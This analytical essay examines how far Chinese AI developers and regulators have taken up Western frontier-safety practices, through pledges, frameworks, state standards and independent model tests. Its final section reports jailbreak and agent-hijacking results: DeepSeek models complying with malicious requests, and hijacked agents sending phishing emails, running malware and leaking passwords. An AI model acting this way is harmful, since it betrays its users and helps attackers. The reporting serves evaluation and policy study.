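Chinese developers' safety pledges are the most direct test of the assimilation view. Western companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks, so if Chinese developers now have them too, the idea probably came from abroad. It is less clear whether Chinese developers do have such frameworks, or whether meetings were needed for the idea to reach China.

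### Who kept the Seoul promises

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to define them clearly enough that people could tell whether a model had crossed one.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article from the second half of 2025, reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance worldwide was "patchy". The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Of the seven that had signed the commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Zhipu and the French company Mistral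 still had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published. The 2026 edition is probably more reliable, because it explicitly says that Zhipu has no public framework and urges the company to write one. The discrepancy may arise because the institute relies partly on companies' survey responses.

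Mistral broke the same promise as Zhipu, even though it is based in France, which has independent courts and a free press. This suggests that China's political system doesn't fully explain Zhipu's failure. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee much, though. xAI's framework includes numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to a decision about releasing the model.

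The institute also notes that Western companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. No Chinese law required developers to publish a frontier framework.

### The pledge of December 2024

Chinese companies made a larger collective promise at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 of them signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, they promised to:

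- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, for example by red-teaming;
- protect data better;
- secure the software and hardware that models run on;
- be more transparent and let outsiders oversee them;
- do research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

The pledge emphasizes thresholds much less than the Seoul commitments do. For example, if a signatory finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, the pledge commits it to timely measures against risks, but none of the six promises covers whether it may release the model in the meantime.

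CAICT then asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they use for testing. It encouraged them to share methods of evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a clear channel of Western influence through a Chinese ministry's think tank, but it didn't require engagement, since anyone can read both documents on the companies' websites. There seems to be no public account of what each company sent to CAICT.

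Chinese companies signed an updated pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Five of them had not signed the previous December. The new text calls for companies to assess the risk of misuse "in frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

DeepSeek did not sign in the July round. That may not mean much, since it had already signed the first version and the Future of Life Institute still counts it as a signatory. Zhang and colleagues also cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. DeepSeek hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't check, but if the report is right, it went further in practice than some companies that signed twice.

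The alliance has also responded to problems inside China. It organised a separate pledge on AI agent safety, which 13 companies signed. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular in China, the alliance collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Was the convergence imagined?

The China Media Project argues that Western readers of the December pledge mistook political control for a shared idea of safety. Part of its evidence is its finding that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to the state standard that followed. Work on the standard had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew what regulators meant by *anquan* when they signed. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to drafting the standard, treats advocacy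 of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Two scientists who worked on the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, who both see Chinese and Western ideas of safety converging. Despite this contact with Western researchers, the two scientists contributed to a standard that puts political content first, which is some evidence against the assimilation view.

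DeepSeek helped draft a Chinese safety standard that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. Taking part is arguably weak evidence of what else a company believes. A chatbot has to meet the regulator's standards before its developer can legally launch it in China, so any developer would want a say in them. DeepSeek also reportedly tests for self-replication, which has nothing to do with censorship.

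Another reply is that official thinking kept changing after the China Media Project published its critique in summer 2025. That September, Chinese standards bodies released a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first.

The critique is better supported as a claim about priorities. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that the authorities still concentrate on content. If developers follow rules that are mostly about content, most of their safety work will be about content too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing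 control of AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. Many Western officials would agree with that ranking.

### What 44 documents have in common

The argument about the pledge depends on a few phrases in one text. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI, which produced 430 quotations. Two researchers then separately graded how closely the countries agreed on each topic and discussed any differences until they reached a consensus.

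| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; bias; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in new conditions; models nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
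| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The two sides agree most on fairly ordinary matters, such as whether a system works reliably. On dangerous capabilities, the most important topic for frontier frameworks, they named some of the same dangers but framed them differently. CAICT's tests treated hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A chatbot that repeats a school textbook's paragraph about nerve agents could therefore fail a test like CAICT's but pass one based on the order.

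Siddiqui and colleagues also found signs of movement in both directions. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. But a Tencent white paper cited American model evaluations, so at least one large Chinese company was following them.

The study measures wording, which is at most evidence about the first two steps of the five-step scale. It predates the Seoul commitments and the December pledge. On the American side, 161 of the 189 quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A repeat of the study might find less agreement because American policy changed. The researchers were looking for promising topics for talks, and the lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, but they published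 the weak matches along with the strong ones.

### A Chinese framework beside an American one

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework was much closer to what the Seoul signatories had promised. Version 2.0 followed in 2026.

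The table compares the 2025 version, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, with OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, based mainly on the Future of Life Institute's description. OpenAI's framework is a good comparison because CAICT had pointed Chinese companies to it.

| Element | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers | Any developer that chooses to adopt it | OpenAI itself |
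| Risks named | Cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control, among others | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Thresholds | "Yellow lines" give early warning; "red lines" mark unacceptable risk | "High" means a greater risk of existing kinds of severe harm; "Critical" means new kinds |
| Tests | Forecasts before training, tests before release, monitoring afterwards; names particular benchmarks | Tests for each risk, but no clear link between a threshold and a particular test or score |
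| Consequences | More protection and oversight near a yellow line; possible limits on development or release past a red one | Security and safeguards at "High"; a halt to development at "Critical" |
| Publication | Framework public, with test results for Chinese and foreign models | Framework public, with test results in reports on new models; no written duty to notify any outside body |

The Chinese framework and OpenAI's have much the same structure, but the Chinese one is more specific about how to test for one of its biological red lines, which concerns models that make harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. It names two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both from American researchers. These consist of multiple-choice questions, though, and a model can score well on them without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI's framework defines the harm to be avoided more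 precisely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The most important difference is in the first row. OpenAI wrote rules for its own models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a template for other developers, so a Chinese company that ignores it has not broken a promise. The Future of Life Institute complains, however, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers.

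Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. They base this on China's emergency law, which divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Thresholds and planned safeguards would fall under prevention, and regular model tests under monitoring. If regulators adopted the idea, a practice that began at Anthropic would enter Chinese law as disaster planning, and many officials might never think of it as foreign.

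### How the ideas travelled

The main Track 2 channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. In their first statement, from Ditchley, England, in October 2023, participants called for coordinated global action. At a second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies. In a statement from London in April 2026, they warned that AI is reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology.

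Some of the Chinese participants have influence at home. Andrew Yao, one of the conveners, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. Experts at a Beijing laboratory quoted the Venice meeting's warnings when they explained China's first AI Safety Governance Framework in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, so the warnings can be traced from a scientists' meeting into official debate. The phrase "red lines" is weaker evidence of influence, because Chinese officials have long used it for many kinds of limits, including the minimum area of farmland.

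Chinese concern about losing control of AI predates the dialogues. Chinese scientists had warned of catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. In 2021, two years before the Ditchley meeting, an official advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control.

Concordia AI is the most active go-between. It convenes safety discussions in China, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The Shanghai framework that Concordia co-wrote draws on foreign practice, and the Shanghai laboratory's published tests used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks tested and the methods used were now closer to those in American and British tests. Concordia also writes the English newsletter from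 which many foreigners learn about Chinese AI safety. It has an interest in reporting progress, but it has pointed out that nothing enforces the December pledge.

Engagement had its clearest effect on China's effort to set up an AI safety institute. At Bletchley in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how a group of Chinese experts then sought a counterpart. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea in response to the American physicist Max Tegmark. The following month, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the Chinese institute.

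The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose among them. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

China probably would not have created the association, its counterpart to foreign institutes, if those institutes had not existed. But the association mostly represents China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models, and in late 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Johnston would call this social influence, and so far it has affected who speaks for China more than what Chinese developers do.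 The association's main domestic contribution was convening the session where companies renewed their pledge in July 2025.

These contacts have lasted through some political trouble. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on a trade blacklist, which makes American researchers wary of working with it. The Shanghai framework still came out four months later, and the scientists' dialogues continued.

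Chinese and Western experts produced the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University, who also sits on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They recommend testing the most dangerous models before release, against thresholds set in advance. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, but it does not commit their employers to anything.

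### Who publishes what at the end of 2026

No large Chinese company appears to have published its own frontier safety framework. In the table, "no" means the Future of Life Institute looked for one in mid-2026 and found none, and "none known" means public sources don't mention one.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | December 2024 pledge | Own frontier framework | Other safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
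| Zhipu | Signed | Signed | No | Answered the institute's safety survey |
| MiniMax | Signed | Signed | None known | Contributed to the World Internet Conference's study |
| 01.AI | Signed | Signed | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | No | Reported tests, unpublished |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | No | White paper on the security of its model platform |
| Baidu | Not signed | Signed | None known | White paper on the security of AI infrastructure |
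| Huawei | Not signed | Signed | None known | White paper on AI security and privacy |
| Tencent | Not signed | Signed | None known | Report on the safety and ethics of large models |
| ByteDance | Not signed | Signed through a subsidiary | None known | New safety department |

Judging by their titles, most of the white papers are about computer security. That work is useful, but a company with secure servers can still release a model that helps someone attack a hospital. The World Internet Conference study calls for ways to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, which suggests that its contributors don't think existing checks are enough.

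If the assimilation view is right, the developers with the most foreign contact should go furthest in adopting Western safety norms. Shanghai AI Laboratory fits, though a state-backed institute has less to lose from caution than a company with a product to sell. Zhipu fits less well. It signed the Seoul commitments, sends people to international meetings and answered a survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba ignored. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. He was the only head of the nine graded companies to do so. The Future of Life Institute finds Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, but the company still hasn't published the framework it promised in 2024.

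The institute's reviewers say that Zhipu, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, leaves extreme risks to government guidance, an approach they call "complete passivity". This is close to the non-comparability view's prediction that firms will sign and then do what the state wants. Some people the Asia Society met in China offered another excuse, that American chip controls leave developers too little computing power for safety tests. The shortage may rule out large tests, but writing down a threshold takes almost no computing power.

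Chinese developers may now be taking safety measures beyond those in their pledges and frameworks. In August 2026 Zhipu said its new model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu was releasing the model in stages, and in October that the developer of Kimi, another Chinese model, was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

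If Zhipu staged the release because it feared what hackers might do with GLM-5.3, it did roughly what a frontier framework would have required, even though it had no such framework. Safety in parallel predicts this kind of caution once a company's own model could cause it trouble. But Zhipu may have borrowed the method from Anthropic, which restricted access to Mythos earlier in the year. A published framework would help outsiders judge such decisions by letting them compare each one with a rule the company had set beforehand.

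## China's state rules for AI

The reviewers who accused Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba of "complete passivity" meant that these companies wait for the government to tell them what to do about extreme risks. The government already gives them detailed instructions on other subjects. In 2021 and 2022 China became the first country to adopt detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Its regulators now also test chatbots before the public can use them. A one-party state can evidently make AI developers test their models, but so far China has made them test mainly for political content, and it keeps most of the results private.

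### How a chatbot gets to market

The central regulation is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. It covers services for the public in mainland China. In the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that, for example, incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It also requires them to prevent discrimination, respect trade secrets and avoid endangering anyone's health.

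A service that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures say little about how this works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter.) For the developer in Hangzhou, it would go roughly like this:

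1. The company enters its chatbot in the algorithm registry, which China created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. This is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the regulators accounts so that they, or contractors working for them, can question the model before release.
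4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Once they are satisfied, they announce the registration and the chatbot can open to the public.

The lawyers said that the procedure kept changing, and their accounts sometimes conflicted. Scholars also disagree about how closely it resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies only have to register, while Sheehan says regulators treat registration more like a licence, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for chatbots open to the public.

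By August 2024 the regulators had accepted 190 models. They don't publish rejections, and no company fails outright, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had registered, but some of the others were university projects that may never have applied.

### Test questions and pass marks

The tests in the second step follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates it in full. These are the main tests:

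| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

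The last test prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the chatbot must be able to discuss them acceptably. Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets.

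The standard is officially only a recommendation, but regulators often ask for more than it requires, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the 2024 draft. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions, well above the required 2,000. The standard also has weaknesses. It doesn't require red-teaming, developers test their own models, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing says developers could hide forbidden training data from regulators. CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies are competing so hard.

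A model can pass the main test while giving 100 bad answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for censorship, because keyword filters will catch some of those answers later. The same pass mark would make no sense for questions about biological weapons, where a single useful answer might be enough to help someone make one.

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A technical document from February 2024 had warned developers about such dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves. The next draft dropped that warning, along with its mention of chemical and biological weapons, and the final list doesn't restore it.

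### The scandals behind the rules

Sheehan finds that China's top leaders set general priorities but did not design the early AI rules. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies did most of the design work, often in response to a scandal.

The first dispute was over whether editors or algorithms should choose the news. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao, which picked stories by algorithm, needed no editor-in-chief. The Party's main newspaper replied that editors mattered even more in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The later rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to intervene by hand so that prominent stories fit "mainstream value orientations".

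The same regulation protects food delivery workers. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery companies' algorithms set deadlines so short that riders ran red lights, and some died. Within a year, draft rules required companies to protect riders' pay and rest. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that this provision was a response to the article and the public anger it caused.

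Journalists exposed a danger that did not threaten the Party and a regulator acted on it, which is evidence against the strongest form of the non-comparability view. But the police often detained riders who led strikes, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser. People affected by a rule are often the first to notice that a company is ignoring it, and here the state discouraged them from organising. Sheehan can't say whether the rules improved riders' lives, and he notes anecdotal evidence that their work is still gruelling.

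### Labels, companions and agents

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content also began with public alarm. In 2019 a video that put one actress's face on another went viral, and the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch. That November the government required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

A fuller regulation took effect in January 2023. It requires a digital watermark in all generated content, plus a visible label if the content might mislead the public. Tencent influenced the regulation's scope, probably by accident. Its research institute had proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and regulators adopted the term along with a broad definition that includes ordinary generated text. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, a newer national standard,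 mandatory since September 2025, specifies the format of labels and the data that files must contain.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. If they did, the rules changed what companies do (step four) almost immediately. Officials had already shown concern at home, since a government-backed framework warned about emotional dependence on AI in September 2025.

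The state's work on AI agents was less advanced in spring 2026. Concordia AI reports that several agencies issued warnings when OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread in China that winter. The national computer emergency team explained how hidden instructions in a web page could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which was viewed more than a million times on a popular social network. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely, and work on a national standard for agent security was already under way. Warnings and draft guides don't bind developers, but China's first rules on other kinds of AI also grew out of improvised responses like these.

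### Where catastrophic risk appears

Catastrophic risks appear mainly in documents that are not legally binding. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which also lists emotional dependence as a risk. TC260 and the computer emergency team released it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

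In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. The document warns that flaws in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use one to train "malicious models" more easily. Its proposed remedy is weak, because it only calls for more careful assessment of how flaws spread.

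The framework acknowledges that AI could help terrorists learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training. It says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the aim was to guard against runaway risks to human survival.

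Sheehan and Singer think such language is mostly meant for Chinese officials and developers rather than foreigners, because the government launched the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. The first version also led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. But the framework covers nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the priority.

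The 2025 emergency plan that lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes instructs government bodies but sets no tests for developers. TC260 has also issued practical guidelines on responding to security incidents at generative AI services, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents*.

In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, included agents, companion services, data protection and a system for grading risks, but did not mention weapons or loss of control.

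In February 2026, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, expanded its voluntary safety tests to include frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 showed that many agents that run on personal devices struggled to refuse malicious tasks. CAICT does not name the systems it tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies could register for another round in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow, but the announced tests covered only some of the new risks.

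| Measure | Date | Main concern | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Content, users' rights, delivery workers | Companies |
| Rules on synthetic media | January 2023 | Misleading or political content, labels | Companies |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Content, discrimination, privacy | Providers of public services |
| National emergency plan | 2025 | AI incidents, among many disasters | Government bodies |
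| Labelling standard | September 2025 | Labels and hidden data | Companies |
| Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Nearly 30 risks, including weapons and loss of control | Nobody |
| Safety standard for generative AI | November 2025 | 31 risks, with political content first | Nobody formally, but registration relies on it |
| CAICT's benchmark | February 2026 | Content, agents, deception, loss of control | Nobody |
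| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | Companion chatbots and similar services | Companies |

A national AI law could make some of the warnings binding. In early 2026, two groups of legal scholars published proposals that call for monitoring extreme risks throughout a model's life. One proposal would require developers to take measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. The government has shown interest in legislating on AI but has not committed to a general law.

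### What the political system helps and hinders

China issued the Interim Measures about eight months after ChatGPT appeared. Its regulators can demand access to a chatbot before its public release and delay that release indefinitely. The US government can test models before release only if the companies agree, so China's rule on such testing is stricter. However, the two governments mostly test for different dangers.

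China could use the same regulatory tools for other dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the algorithm registry as scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to build. A regulator that can make companies filter subversive content out of their training data could also make them filter out instructions for growing viruses. Testing would be harder, because a censor can tell quickly whether an answer insults the Party, but it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer would help a novice in a laboratory. Sheehan and Singer find that China's tests for frontier risks lag behind American ones.

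The Interim Measures also leave a gap, because they exempt companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research without registering it. It's also unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as offering a service. Anthropic's critics found a similar gap in its legal framework.

Secrecy is more damaging than slowness. Chinese regulators do not disclose the questions they ask a chatbot before approving it, though the people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that political content comes first. The rules themselves can also be hard to find. China finalised a standard on training data in April 2025, but CSET says in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, its translation of the draft, that it had not seen a public copy of the final text.

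A foreign researcher therefore can't learn from the registration process whether a Chinese model is safe, and neither can a journalist at *Renwu*.

No Chinese regulator appears to have punished a developer for neglecting a catastrophic risk, and the binding rules give regulators little basis to do so. This supports the claim that political control comes first, but it does not show that the system is incapable of anything else. The same regulators have acted on working conditions, face-swapping and companion chatbots once these caused concern at home, a pattern that Safety in parallel predicts.

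### Did China borrow its rules?

Chinese officials and scholars read foreign work on AI closely. Sheehan found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, described a US military project to detect fake videos. Tencent's report on "deep synthesis" summarised American and European bills. Even the *Renwu* article drew on Chinese sociologists who often cited American colleagues. In each case the ideas spread through publications, so these examples show foreign influence but not that official talks were needed.

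Clauses borrowed from foreign law are harder to find in Chinese rules. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* mentions the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research as a possible inspiration for a Chinese exemption, but the resemblance doesn't prove copying. Europe's indirect influence may be stronger. The Interim Measures rest partly on China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which shares much of its structure with the EU's earlier data protection regulation.

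China regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media first, when there were few Western laws to copy. Its rule on watermarks and labels was in force more than a year before the EU AI Act, which also requires labels on deepfakes. European and Chinese rules have become more alike here, but there is no obvious sign that Europe was following China, and both were reacting to the same technology.

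Foreign influence on China's AI rules is most plausible for catastrophic risks. The technical document that warned developers about weapons and self-copying models came out three months after the Bletchley summit. If the summit prompted that warning, its effect on the standard was brief, because the next draft left the warning out. Framework 2.0 included these risks again, but this is harder to attribute to any single meeting because Chinese scientists had been discussing them for years.

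Foreign safety practices are now most likely to enter Chinese rules through Zhou Bowen's working group, because his laboratory co-wrote the framework that resembles OpenAI's. At the group's first meeting, he also suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results, which would require Chinese testers to show foreigners their methods.

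## Independent tests of Chinese AI models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which puts the models' behaviour at step five of the scale. Foreign researchers can therefore test the models without waiting for Chinese testers to show them their methods.

Testers look for two main weaknesses. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Agent hijacking happens when an AI agent working for one person obeys malicious instructions planted by someone else.

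### DeepSeek in 2025

The best-known figures come from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek did badly on safety:

- When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, went along with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models went along with 8 percent.
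- Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

In December 2024, DeepSeek signed the Chinese companies' pledge, which mentions red-teaming. When it released R1-0528 the following May, it either hadn't tested the model against a common jailbreak or released it despite the result. China's mandatory tests concentrate on political content and might not have caught the vulnerability.

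The figure of 12 times is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. It could mean that hijacking attempts succeeded 1% of the time against American agents and 12% of the time against DeepSeek's, or 5% and 60%.

CAISI also has a policy aim. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for malign foreign influence. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide to dismiss as propaganda, but its size may depend on the choice of jailbreak, because American companies could already have trained their models to resist a common one.

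### Zhipu and Moonshot in 2026

CAISI's later findings are more mixed. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The wording is very cautious, but the finding is easier to believe because it does not help promote American AI.

The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block requests to carry out cyberattacks or develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

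K3 was less skilled at these attacks than the best American models. It scored 32 percent on a Carnegie Mellon University test of exploit development, which CAISI says put it ahead of GLM-5.2. The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network.

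An American model would therefore be more dangerous in an attack if its safeguards failed, but K3 did not need a jailbreak. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are now so close to the frontier that nobody can keep these abilities from criminals. K3's results suggest that the gap is wider than this implies, though a criminal attacking a small firm doesn't need the best model.

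### Misuse and loss of control

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai risk framework, runs China's first platform for monitoring catastrophic risks from AI models. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered models from 15 developers around the world in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia AI scored the models for capability and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model poses more risk on this measure if it becomes more capable without becoming safer.

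Over the previous year the highest risk score had risen in all four areas, with increases ranging from 17 percent in chemistry to 50 percent in loss of control. Among Chinese models, the risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. The loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok, an American model, rose sharply.

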